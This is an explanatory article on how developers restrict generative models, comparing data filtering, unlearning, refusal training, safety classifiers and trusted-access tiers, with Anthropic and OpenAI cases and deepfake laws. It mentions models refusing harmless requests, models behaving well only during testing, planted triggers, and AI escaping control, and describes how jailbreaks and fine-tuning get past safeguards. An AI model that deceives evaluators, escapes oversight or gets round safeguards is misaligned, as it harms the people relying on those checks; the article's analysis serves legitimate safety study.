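# Restricting What Generative Models Can Produce, and the Costs of Removing Capabilities

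## What it means to restrict a model, and where a restriction can be placed

Generative models are AI systems that learn patterns from existing material and produce new material of the same kind, such as text, images, computer code or protein designs. Developers, researchers and governments have proposed many ways to limit what these models produce, out of concern about outputs ranging from false medical advice to help with building weapons. Most of the debate is about language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The same language model answers schoolchildren, nurses, virologists and criminals, so a limit aimed at one group tends to affect the others too.

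Comparing the proposals requires some understanding of how models are made. Restricting the text a model learns from and restricting the requests it receives can look identical to a user, but one may be much harder for a determined person to bypass than the other.

### How developers make and serve a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and calculates how likely each possible next token is (a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). It picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) calls such models "complex probability-calculating machines". The calculation uses a vast number of adjustable values called weights, or parameters. An algorithm sets these values during training, and they hold whatever the model has learned.

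In pretraining, the first stage, developers collect and clean a very large amount of text, much of it from the open internet, and train the model to predict the next token. When the model predicts badly, the algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, reports that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has learned grammar, chemistry and the plots of novels by predicting text but has not been trained to answer people.

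In post-training, developers give the model example answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), or they collect human ratings of its answers and adjust its weights to favour the kinds of answers people rate highly (reinforcement learning from human feedback). This stage needs less computation than pretraining but a great deal of human labour.

When a company deploys a model, it seldom offers users the model alone. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and software that processes content. Users send requests to the company's computers and get text back, and the company can inspect both on the way.

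A developer can intervene in the training data, in the weights, or in the system around the finished model. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) calls these the data, learning and system layers. The paper argues that developers should treat hard limits on capability as a separate goal from teaching a model good values.

### One request at three points

Suppose a user asks for detailed, practical help with enhancing a pathogen (making a disease-causing microbe more dangerous to people). A developer who wants to keep every user from getting that help can act at any of the three points.

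At the data stage, the developer can use data filtering, which removes the relevant text before pretraining so that the model never learns from it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such a filter for hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They used a language model to compile a list of telltale terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Any training document containing two or more of those terms went to a small classifier trained on expert-labelled examples, and was removed if it scored above a threshold. More than 90% of the text never needed the classifier, and filtering took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model. Their strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A model trained on the remaining text has little to draw on when it receives the request about the pathogen.

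In 2023, Ji and colleagues expected developers of large models to rely on methods other than editing the training data, because the effects of editing such large datasets were hard to predict. But by 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues) counted filtering among the most common safeguards for language models that anyone can download. The paper also describes a newer, related method, in which developers concentrate hazardous knowledge in a small subset of the weights during training and remove that subset before release. This gives the developer two models, one of which keeps the capability and could be restricted to trusted users.

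The usual restriction at the learning stage is refusal training, in which developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with answers that decline to help. The refusals carry over, imperfectly, to requests the training did not include. Unlearning goes further and is meant to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. One technique that O'Brien and colleagues tested, circuit breaking, trains small additions to the weights to keep the model's internal activity the same on harmless text but make it mathematically unrelated to the original activity on hazardous text, which scrambles the processing. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) objects to the assumption, shared by refusal training, unlearning and filtering, that hazardous knowledge should be less accessible to the model itself. It proposes marking the hazardous sentences during training and teaching the model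 both to predict the dangerous answer and to refuse to give it.

A restriction at the system stage leaves the weights unchanged and puts other software between the model and the user. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is restricted this way for biology. A safety classifier, which is a separate and smaller AI system, flags the request about the pathogen, and a less capable model answers it instead.

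Companies tend to combine these measures. Anthropic says it trains Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests, uses classifiers, and analyzes patterns of misuse after the fact, because each measure alone is imperfect.

### Why a refusal does not show inability

A capability is something a model can do if asked in the right way, whether or not it normally does it. Suppression stops a model from showing a capability it still has, while removal eliminates the capability, so that no request brings it out. Refusal training and classifiers suppress capabilities. Data filtering and unlearning aim to remove them, but may not succeed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes unlearning in one place as making models lack a capability and in another as suppressing it. This loose usage fits the evidence, since Siddiqui and colleagues note that several studies have found traces of supposedly unlearned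 knowledge that later re-emerged.

Users can easily confuse a model that withholds a capability with one that lacks it. A polite refusal of the request about the pathogen does not indicate what the weights contain. For example, according to the system card (the technical document published with a release), Anthropic built Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same underlying weights. It released Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, and released Fable 5 to the public with additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The capabilities that the public version withholds are therefore still in the weights.

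Anthropic also does not treat refusals as evidence of safety when it measures danger. For much of its testing on biological weapons, it used a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the harmlessness safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer would score low whether or not it had the capability being tested. Even the helpful-only version showed some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of the tasks, but Anthropic judged the effect too small to change its conclusions.

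Two further kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's restrictions, can succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps, and such prompts add little knowledge that the model did not already have. O'Brien and colleagues also report that a few hundred steps of further training, often fewer, consistently undid earlier attempts to make safeguards tamper-resistant. So little training could hardly teach a model virology from scratch, so the model probably had the knowledge all along.

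A model can also be willing to help but unable to. A companion post, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, points out that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help with one, even if it never refuses. Because willingness and ability vary separately, a test of one is a poor test of the other.

This makes removal hard to prove. A single good answer shows that a capability is present, but many bad answers may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states formally that behavioural tests put a lower bound on what a model can do, and that they put an upper bound on it only if the model's answers reflect its full ability. Anyone who argues from such tests alone that a model lacks a skill has to make that assumption.

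Removal can also be partial. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered weapons-related text out of pretraining data at Anthropic and compared the resulting model with a matching unfiltered one on multiple-choice questions about hazardous science. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which, as the researchers report, is a 33% reduction when measured from the 25% expected by chance. But the unfiltered model scored less than nine points above chance, so we can infer little from this result about how filtering would affect a model with real expertise.

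The definition also has a gap. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when the prompt contained it, for example because a search tool had supplied it. Filtering removes stored knowledge but not the general skill of reading a document and applying it, which would be hard to remove without ruining the model.

### What people mean by limiting outputs

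Restricting a model can mean at least three things. It can mean banning a kind of content, whatever skills the model has. It can also mean removing a skill, or changing how the model presents its answers so that people who see them can better judge them.

Image generators show the difference more clearly than chatbots do. Some people use them to make fake nude pictures of real people. A company can ban this content by blocking requests for it. A developer can target the model's ability to make it by leaving nude images out of the training data, though this doesn't help viewers recognise fakes. The developer can also allow the pictures but mark them as AI-made, which doesn't prevent anyone from making them. The mark can be a watermark, a faint pattern that detection software recognises, or a label in the file recording that an AI system made the picture.

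For text, the third aim mostly concerns confidence. Ji and colleagues listed inaccurate information among their reasons for controlling outputs, alongside toxic text and malicious use, because people were already citing chatbots as if they were reference works. Three years later, the experts who tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic complained that it presented calculated quantities with the same confidence whether it had sourced them, interpolated them or made them up. Blocking the topic would be an odd way to fix this, since marking guesses as guesses would address the complaint without removing any of the model's skills.

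Evidence about one of these aims may not apply to the others. A successful jailbreak is evidence against using a filter to enforce a ban, but it doesn't show whether developers could have removed the skill or whether readers would check an answer marked as uncertain.

### Dual use, and two kinds of mistake

Much dangerous knowledge is dual use, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful ends, and this makes banning content or removing a skill much harder. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples from medicine. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier's input is usually little more than the text of a request, and someone with bad intentions can write the request to sound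 like research.

Any filter makes both false positives, where it blocks a harmless request, and false negatives, where it lets a harmful one through. Moving the threshold at which a classifier fires reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Reducing both takes a better classifier. Developers who worry more about false negatives set a safety margin, which means they block requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a margin wide enough to catch almost every question about biology, and narrowed it in August 2026. Data filtering involves the same tradeoff, and O'Brien and colleagues chose to discard too much rather than too little.

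Mistakes are harder to count than the definitions suggest. Anthropic's post describes a false positive as the classifier firing on material outside its intended scope, and that scope includes dual-use work in virology, toxicology and molecular design. If a vaccine researcher's harmless virology question is sent to the weaker model, the researcher gets a worse answer, but the case doesn't count as a false positive. The affected group is not small, since Anthropic still advises on its support page against using the Fable models, up to version 5.2, for professional biology research and drug development.

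### Models behind a company's filter, and models anyone can download

All of this filtering works only if the company runs the model. An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or one of Meta's Llama models, has parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. People have good reasons to want these models. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines, and a university that cannot afford to train a large model can study one or adapt it to a neglected language.

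A filter is separate software, so anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without it. Maiwald and colleagues write that safety classifiers on an open-weight model "can simply be removed". The developer also cannot see requests, suspend accounts or recall the downloaded copies. Fine-tuning can undo refusal training as well. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that the training data offers the most robust line of defence for these models, because removing a filter does not give a model knowledge that its weights lack. Further training could add that knowledge, but researchers disagree about how much effort this takes.

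The contrast holds only while a company keeps its weights secret. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that a highly sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unguarded biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without its filters, but could not use a capability that the developer had fully removed.

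### Four positions

Some researchers want to remove the most dangerous capabilities from the model, so that neither a jailbreak nor a leak can make them available. Developers such as Anthropic prefer to keep the capabilities and control who can use them. They filter what the public can get and offer vetted users a version with fewer restrictions, an arrangement called trusted access. Others worry more about people trusting outputs too much than about models revealing dangerous knowledge, so they want outputs that people trust less. Critics of all three approaches object to most limits on what models produce, because they think the limits often do more harm than the outputs would.

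Much of the disagreement is factual. The parties dispute whether removal works and lasts, how much restrictions harm people who had a legitimate use for the answer, and whether limiting one model prevents any harm when similar tools exist elsewhere. They also disagree about what a company owes its users, especially whether it must tell them when a restriction has changed their answer.

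## The case for models that lack the capability

If a developer can remove a dangerous capability rather than suppress it, an attacker who gets past every other safeguard still gets no useful help. The developer also doesn't have to recognise the attacker's request to stop it.

### Safely scoped models

In *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023), the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper proposed that advanced models in high-stakes settings should know only what their intended use requires. This is called scoping. His proposal still allows for broad abilities, since many systems need them. He gives the example of an image generator, which can be useful for other purposes without being good at making fake pornography of real people.

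A developer can scope a model by listing what is allowed or what is forbidden. In the first approach, which Casper calls passive scoping, the developer trains the model for its intended task and tries to make it incapable of everything else. In the second, which he calls active scoping, the developer targets only particular abilities.

Casper's main reason for scoping is that developers can't foresee every way a model might fail. The model may contain a planted trigger, behave well only during testing, or be open to a misuse that nobody thought of. This reason favours listing what a model is allowed to do over listing what is forbidden. A model that can do only one job probably lacks the ability to cause a disaster outside that job, even one that nobody predicted, while a list of forbidden topics covers only the dangers its writers thought of. But nobody can list everything a general chatbot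 should know, so the forbidden list is the practical choice for chatbots, even though it gives up much of the protection against unforeseen failures.

Casper thought ordinary fine-tuning was a poor tool for this because it rewards a model's outward behaviour and does little to make the model forget anything. He compared it to "learning a thin wrapper around general-purpose mechanisms". He wanted developers to change the training data or the model's internal workings instead.

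He also described what success would look like, using the example of a model scoped to be useless for bioterrorism. It should fail a test on making new pathogens, even if the test is in a language with little training text, the tester uses a jailbreak, or someone has fine-tuned the model on a small amount of related data. It should be of little help even when the user pastes relevant papers into the prompt. Researchers should not be able to tell from its internal activity whether a described procedure would work. It should still be a good general assistant that can pass AP Biology, an exam for American high-school students.

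This is a far stricter standard than refusing to answer. Two years later, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues built filtered models that did not fully meet it, because the models could use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt.

### Facts, tendencies and skills

Casper first divided what a developer might remove into facts, such as the ingredients and steps for making a weapon, and tendencies, such as dishonesty. In a reply to Casper's post, the researcher Thomas Kwa pointed out that GPT-4's knowledge of coding fits neither group, because it doesn't reduce to a list of facts, yet removing it seems possible. Casper agreed and added skills as a third group. Kwa's priorities for removal included an AI system's ability to improve itself or to escape its developers' control.

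Facts are the easiest of these to remove. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, gave the example of a blueprint for an atomic bomb. He thought most information has many uses, but a small fraction is best left out of the training data. A search tool can supply it to authorised people who need it.

Removing skills is more contentious than removing facts. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* argues that developers could remove most skills the same way as facts, because a skill depends on information. For instance, nobody can write Python code without knowing Python's syntax. That example is convincing because Python's syntax has little use outside Python. Attack software is a harder case because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it.

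A commenter called aog raised a related problem. Much of the research on unlearning grew out of privacy, and a 2023 competition asked entrants to make an age-guessing model forget particular photographs of faces. If a developer can identify the documents that contain dangerous knowledge, it could drop them before training. But a model might learn to carry out cyberattacks from ordinary computer science textbooks, none of which is dangerous alone. Another commenter, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, replied that dropping the explicit documents could still help, because the model might then have to work out the answer in written steps that a monitor could catch. This helps only if someone is monitoring the model and its written steps reflect how it reached the answer.

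*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* argues that removing tendencies such as deceptiveness and cruelty would be more valuable than removing dangerous knowledge, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does. If a model never attempts reward hacking, training cannot reinforce it. The post concedes that tendencies are harder than facts to separate from general ability. Dearnaley added that a model should stop deceiving people but still understand deception, so that it can notice when a user is manipulating it.

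One commenter, MiguelDev, went further and objected to removing any harmful knowledge. A model that has learned only harmless things, he wrote, "will become a rabbit", unable to protect itself from predators. This is a good objection to removing knowledge of dishonesty, but a weaker one to removing the recipe for a nerve agent, since a model that cannot supply the recipe is safe from most tricks for getting it. Still, a user could supply part of a recipe and ask for help with the rest, and a model that knew nothing about the subject might not recognize the danger. Dearnaley's answer was to train on both good and bad material, with labels, and have the model produce only the good kind. This resembles the proposal in *Mark, Don't Erase*, and both leave the capability in the model.

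### Limits that hold in every context

Casper's case is mostly practical. Siddiqui and colleagues give a more general argument, starting from alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. They argue that alignment depends on context, because an answer that is appropriate in a classroom may be unethical or illegal elsewhere. An aligned model therefore has to judge the situation before deciding how to respond.

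The next premise is that users can fake the context, often by presenting a harmful request as educational. Most models can't check a user's claimed profession or purpose, so a plausible false claim can work as well as a true one.

The last premise is that some help is unacceptable in any context. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of detailed operational guidance on making human pathogens more lethal. If no context could justify this help, and users can fake any context that might seem to justify it, the developer needs a limit that applies regardless of context. They use the term "capability control" for setting and enforcing such limits.

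The first two premises are hard to dispute. The argument depends mostly on the last, which is true of very few requests. Even for pathogen enhancement, a government biodefence laboratory might say it had a legitimate reason to ask. A developer who refuses everyone is deciding that the protection justifies the laboratory's loss. That may well be the right decision, but it depends on weighing the protection against the legitimate uses lost, and the result will be different for less dangerous subjects.

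To justify removal rather than just a hard limit, the argument also needs the premise that the limit must hold even when the safeguards around the model fail. Without that premise, the limit could be a classifier that blocked every question about pathogen enhancement, whoever asked. Such a filter would ignore context too, and Siddiqui and colleagues count it as capability control. The premise is reasonable for the worst harms, because jailbreaks and stolen weights can both defeat a classifier.

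### Two objections

The first objection Siddiqui and colleagues consider is that a fully aligned model would need no separate limits, because it would hold back harmful abilities on its own. They reply that attackers can exploit alignment's dependence on context, so developers need absolute prohibitions as a backstop for when alignment fails.

This argument holds for present models, because developers have not produced one whose judgement is good enough to rely on alone. But the objection concerns a fully aligned model, which would take into account that people lie. It could decide never to help with pathogen enhancement, however convincing the story, and so set an absolute limit of its own. A better reply is that anyone who obtains the weights could train away the model's good values, however sound its judgement was at release, but would have to put back any knowledge it lacked.

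Siddiqui and colleagues also reply that relying on post-training alone would harm performance more than spreading the work over several kinds of safeguard. They conjecture that most of the performance lost in safety training comes from limiting capabilities, citing models that refuse harmless requests. Such refusals show that refusal training is imprecise, but not that the alternatives would harm performance less. The paper contains no measurements that would settle the question, so this second reply is a hypothesis.

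The other objection is that removal is futile. Knowledge in a large model may be so spread out and interconnected that nobody can remove the hazardous part without damaging the model's general reasoning. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that perfect removal is difficult, but argue that making the knowledge harder to extract is still worthwhile because most realistic attackers have limited resources.

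This is a good answer to anyone who thinks imperfect removal is worthless, but it concedes a lot, because the researchers set out to defend limits that hold against everyone and now defend only limits that hold against most people. Filters also make dangerous knowledge harder to extract, so the reply gives no special reason to prefer removal. It also doesn't address the damage to general reasoning, which was half of the objection. On that point, the researchers are close to the objectors' view, since they grant in their discussion of dual use that developers must often keep risky knowledge to keep a model capable.

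The paper also acknowledges that a model might rebuild removed knowledge by combining harmless facts that remain, a problem that should get worse as models become better at reasoning. *The case for unlearning* similarly warns that a data filter thorough enough to stop a large model from guessing the missing facts may also make the model worse at related tasks. The developer also has to get the filter right on the first try, because experiments on smaller models are an imperfect guide.

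Researchers can measure how much removing one capability damages others. In the discussion under his post, Casper suggested taking a set of textbooks with a matching exam for each, making a model unlearn one textbook at a time, and testing it on all the exams. If unlearning worked cleanly, only the score on the matching exam would fall. A method that erased mathematics and physics along with biotechnology would fail this test. Another commenter, Gabe M, was fairly optimistic because he thought bioweapons knowledge might form a small cluster separable from the rest of expert biology. If he is right, the futility objection fails for bioweapons, one of the subjects where removal matters most, even if it holds for subjects such as coding.

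### What people want removed, and what the law bans

Proposals for removal mostly concern weapons knowledge, attack software, sexual images of real people, and imitations of particular people, but these categories are often not clearly defined. Casper's list of candidate subjects included virology, nuclear physics and even human psychology, at least for some high-stakes uses. Gabe M thought the harmful material was much narrower. For example, a developer would remove advanced offensive hacking but keep the rest of cybersecurity.

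The problem of recombined knowledge also applies to images. A generator that can draw naked bodies and copy a face from a photograph may be able to combine the two, even if its training data contained no fake nudes. To prevent this by removing a capability, the developer would have to remove one of those two, and both have legitimate uses. Similarly, a developer can leave a singer's recordings out of the training data, but if the product accepts voice samples, a user can upload one of the singer and have the model imitate it.

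Lawmakers have acted against both kinds of imitation, but by other means. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) comes closest to regulating what a model can do. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A company breaks the ban if it offers a system intended for this purpose, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatably produces such material without needing significant technical modification. People who deliberately use an AI system to make the material also break the ban.

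The campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) had supported the ban because existing European rules mainly dealt with how such material spreads on platforms. But according to the regulation's explanatory text, the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images, video or audio. The same text lists cleaning the training data as one acceptable safeguard, alongside refusal training, filters and abuse detection. A company could therefore comply by removing the capability or by keeping it behind a good enough filter.

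In Britain, making or supplying a generator of fake intimate images carries up to three years in prison under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026. The offence covers programs and online services, and applies when a reasonable person would think the maker or supplier intended them for that use. Defendants have a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent use without the depicted person's consent. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, the ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) described the measure as a ban on "nudification tools" and listed separate offences of creating or requesting such an image of an adult.

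Section 72 of the same Act goes further for child sexual abuse images by making it an offence even to possess a generator made or adapted to create them. The maximum sentence is five years, and taking reasonable steps is no defence. This section was not yet in force as of July 2026. According to a factsheet on the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, ministers will be able to let relevant organisations hold such generators for purposes such as testing. Both offences depend on what somebody made, adapted or supplied the tool for, so a general image model is not covered merely because the right prompt could make it produce such a picture.

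The US Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) applies at a later stage, when someone publishes the picture, and does not make it an offence to build the generator. Under the Act, it is a crime to knowingly publish a realistic intimate forgery of an identifiable adult without consent if the publication causes harm or the publisher intends it to. There are exceptions, including for matters of public concern, and separate rules protect children. Platforms must take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

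Laws on non-sexual imitation follow a similar pattern. Tennessee's ELVIS Act allows civil suits against anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is producing a particular person's picture, voice or likeness, knowing that the person has not authorised it. A general-purpose voice generator seems to fall outside that wording.

Denmark's government announced in 2025 that it would use copyright law against deepfakes. The proposal would protect everyone against realistic digital imitations of their personal characteristics, with a separate protection for performers (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The version the IP Helpdesk (2026) describes would make it illegal to publish such imitations without permission, except for satire, parody and social criticism. Those exceptions would not cover seriously harmful misinformation. The government introduced a bill in October 2026,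 according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

None of these measures covers weapons knowledge or attack software, though other laws may, and none requires a developer to remove a capability from a general-purpose model. Advocates of removal are asking for something stricter. For sexual images, they would have to show that a well-filtered model is still too dangerous.

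### A hard case: virology

A company developing a vaccine against a virus and someone planning an attack with the same virus would want much of the same help from a model.

General biology should stay in the model, as Casper's standard requires. Developers could remove detailed guidance on making the virus more lethal, since a vaccine maker rarely needs it. The laboratory skills in between, such as growing the virus, are harder to decide on. Dearnaley used this example in his reply to Casper, noting that the skill of culturing a pathogen can lead to a vaccine or a bioweapon. A vaccine maker and a weapon maker differ in their purpose, and no change to the model's knowledge can remove the skill for only one of them.

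A vaccine company would lose useful help if the developer removed the model's ability to assist with growing viruses, but keeping that ability makes it available to attackers too. A strong model might also combine it with general biology to work out some of the removed guidance on making viruses more lethal, so the two abilities may be harder to separate inside the model than they seem.

Dearnaley's idea of supplying sensitive facts through a search tool would help to some extent. The developer could train the model without those facts and give approved vaccine researchers access to a restricted library that contains them. An attacker who already had the right papers could paste them into the prompt, though finding them and knowing which ones matter takes some expertise. Practical skill is also harder to put into a document than facts are.

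Dearnaley did not propose removing the skill itself. He thought the work needed either a model that understands the work's ethical consequences and is aligned enough to decide well, or a less trusted model whose use is authorised, logged and monitored. A model that decides for itself would have to judge context, and Siddiqui and colleagues consider that judgement too easy to fool, so controlled access is the remaining option, at least for now. Removal still makes sense for the narrower knowledge of how to make a virus deadlier, especially in open-weight models.

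## The developers' position: keep the capability and control who can use it

The leading AI companies have mostly chosen to control access to dangerous capabilities, which was also the option that remained for skills such as growing viruses. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, only to a limited group of organisations that defend critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It hoped to offer that level of capability to all its users once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. In June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and offered Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model, to the Glasswing partners at the same price.

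Anthropic's reasoning starts from uplift, the help a model gives someone beyond what they could get elsewhere, such as from a search engine. The company thought models at this level could give substantial uplift to people planning cyberattacks or biological weapons. But the knowledge is dual use, so removing it would also take it from security engineers and biologists. Anthropic instead put most of the restriction outside the model, where it can differ between customers.

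### From a request to an answer

When a Fable 5 user asks for an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program, the cybersecurity classifier checks the request in two stages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a cheaper model released in July 2026 with nearly the same classifier, describes the design. A probe, which is a detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a separate language model trained to recognise harmful ones. The system uses both results to determine whether to block the conversation.

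Anthropic trained that second model on examples of harmful exchanges and then added attacks generated by automated red-teamers, AI systems that search for ways past a safeguard. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which a model takes many steps, because those can enable widespread abuse.

If the system blocks the request, Fable 5 doesn't answer it. At launch, the request went to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and the user was told about the switch. Anthropic considers this fallback a far better experience than a refusal, and for someone with a harmless question it probably is. An attacker gets no more help than the weaker model would give anyone, and that model has safeguards too.

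How much a fallback protects depends on the gap between the two models, and in biology that gap has narrowed. Since July, Opus 5 has received the biology requests that Fable 5 blocks. In its automated tests of chemical and biological risk, Anthropic found that Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5, and slightly better on some. The company still judged Mythos 5 the stronger model, based on other evidence. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic also pointed to Opus 5's limitations on long, autonomous research tasks, where it expects the most substantial biological risks to arise. If that is right, the fallback still withholds the help that matters most, but the case for it depends on a judgement about long projects, because the automated tests show little difference between the models.

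### Why Anthropic blocked so much

Fable 5 launched with a much larger safety margin than any earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic wanted the margin to let fewer harmful requests through and to limit the harm from jailbreaks, many of which unlock only one narrow behaviour. When the margin is wide, a user who gets slightly past the classifier may get answers only to requests that Anthropic would have been fairly comfortable allowing. Anthropic considered a bypass that Amazon researchers reported in June to be minor in this sense, but the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning of it.

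Anthropic's main concern is a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours. The company says outside researchers found none in over 1,000 hours of a bug bounty, a programme that rewards people for reporting weaknesses. One outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with cyberattacks and got no harmful answers, even with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. These are good results, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial testing period, and a determined attacker would have much longer.

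Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent universal jailbreaks altogether. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. To help detect them, it keeps all traffic with Mythos-class models for 30 days, including from business customers. It has promised not to train on this data, but even customers who never trigger a classifier lose some privacy.

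In August, Anthropic said it had blocked almost all biology at launch because a very broad classifier let it release Fable 5 while it worked on a more precise one. The alternative, it said, was to hold the model back for "weeks or months". That estimate looks realistic, since the more precise classifier arrived about two months after launch.

The comparison leaves out two other options, though. Anthropic could have launched with a smaller margin and accepted more risk, or trained a model without the hazardous knowledge, which would probably have taken much longer. The early release also gave programmers and analysts a better model two months sooner, but the public version performed like its predecessor on most biology questions, so biologists were about as well off as they would have been with a delay.

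### What the classifiers cover

In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories by how much they favour attackers over defenders. Penetration testing, in the second row below, means trying to break into a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
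| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until it has better ways to limit access to known defenders |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that existing tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs, teaching | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

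The high-risk category includes much of security professionals' everyday work. Anthropic says that a legitimate penetration test differs from an attack in its context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authority. A classifier that reads only the text of a conversation can't establish either. Siddiqui and colleagues responded to that problem with limits that apply in every context. For this category, Anthropic instead blocks public use for now and plans to check who people are before giving them access, so that it doesn't have to judge what they say about themselves in each conversation.

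The boundary between the two middle categories also depends on what other models can do. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that no other widely available model can find. Once many models can find a flaw, Anthropic would rather have Fable 5 help people find and repair it. The restricted area should therefore shrink as other models catch up, even if Fable 5 doesn't change.

Earlier models had a much narrower block on biology and chemistry, which covered a small selection of questions related to bioweapons. Anthropic said it widened the block because well-resourced groups might seek help with highly risky research and because models had become better at real scientific work. As evidence of that improvement, it reported a test in which several AI models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, which carries gene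 therapies into cells. The test used unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Mythos-class models, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, did better than sophisticated models built for work on proteins.

The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. But Anthropic notes that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the test is better evidence of an unexpected scientific ability than of an ability to design a weapon.

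The third area is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to give it some of the same abilities. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to distil Claude for competing models in authoritarian countries, and worries that someone could release those models without safeguards. Blocking distillation also protects Anthropic's business, and the safety argument for the block would be weaker if the competitor had equally good safeguards. Anthropic separately limits help with building frontier language models, and at first it did this by a different method from the fallback it uses elsewhere.

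### Who gets the fuller version

Anthropic lifts its restrictions separately for each subject area. The Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. For biology researchers, the company planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones, so a vaccine laboratory approved for help with virus research would not also get help with hacking.

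Weaker models have a similar arrangement. Anthropic opened a Cyber Verification Program when it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, for professionals whose legitimate work the new safeguards would block. Members can use Opus 5 to search for and verify vulnerabilities, and businesses can apply separately to do penetration testing.

By September, this had become Anthropic's standard way to release its strongest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again covers two versions with identical weights. Vetted life scientists can use Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards, and Anthropic planned to add cybersecurity professionals soon after. Anthropic also built Mythos 5.1 into Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. All Enterprise customers can use Claude Security, including those who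 can't use Mythos 5.1 directly. The product resembles Casper's idea of a system that does only one job, although it runs on a general-purpose model.

OpenAI also ties permissions to identity. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access. Ordinary users get GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders can join Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives them the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group, drawn from those who secure critical infrastructure, gets a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version.

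OpenAI illustrates the difference with a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. When an ordinary user asks for a working exploit, ChatGPT flags the chat or declines, and may offer something safer, such as a program that checks whether the installed version is vulnerable. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. It still declines if the user asks it to run the exploit against a live website, and offers to help check systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber responds to that request by building the tool for attacking the live site.

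All three levels rely on roughly the same capability. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Ordinary users therefore have a model that could probably write the exploit but refuses to.

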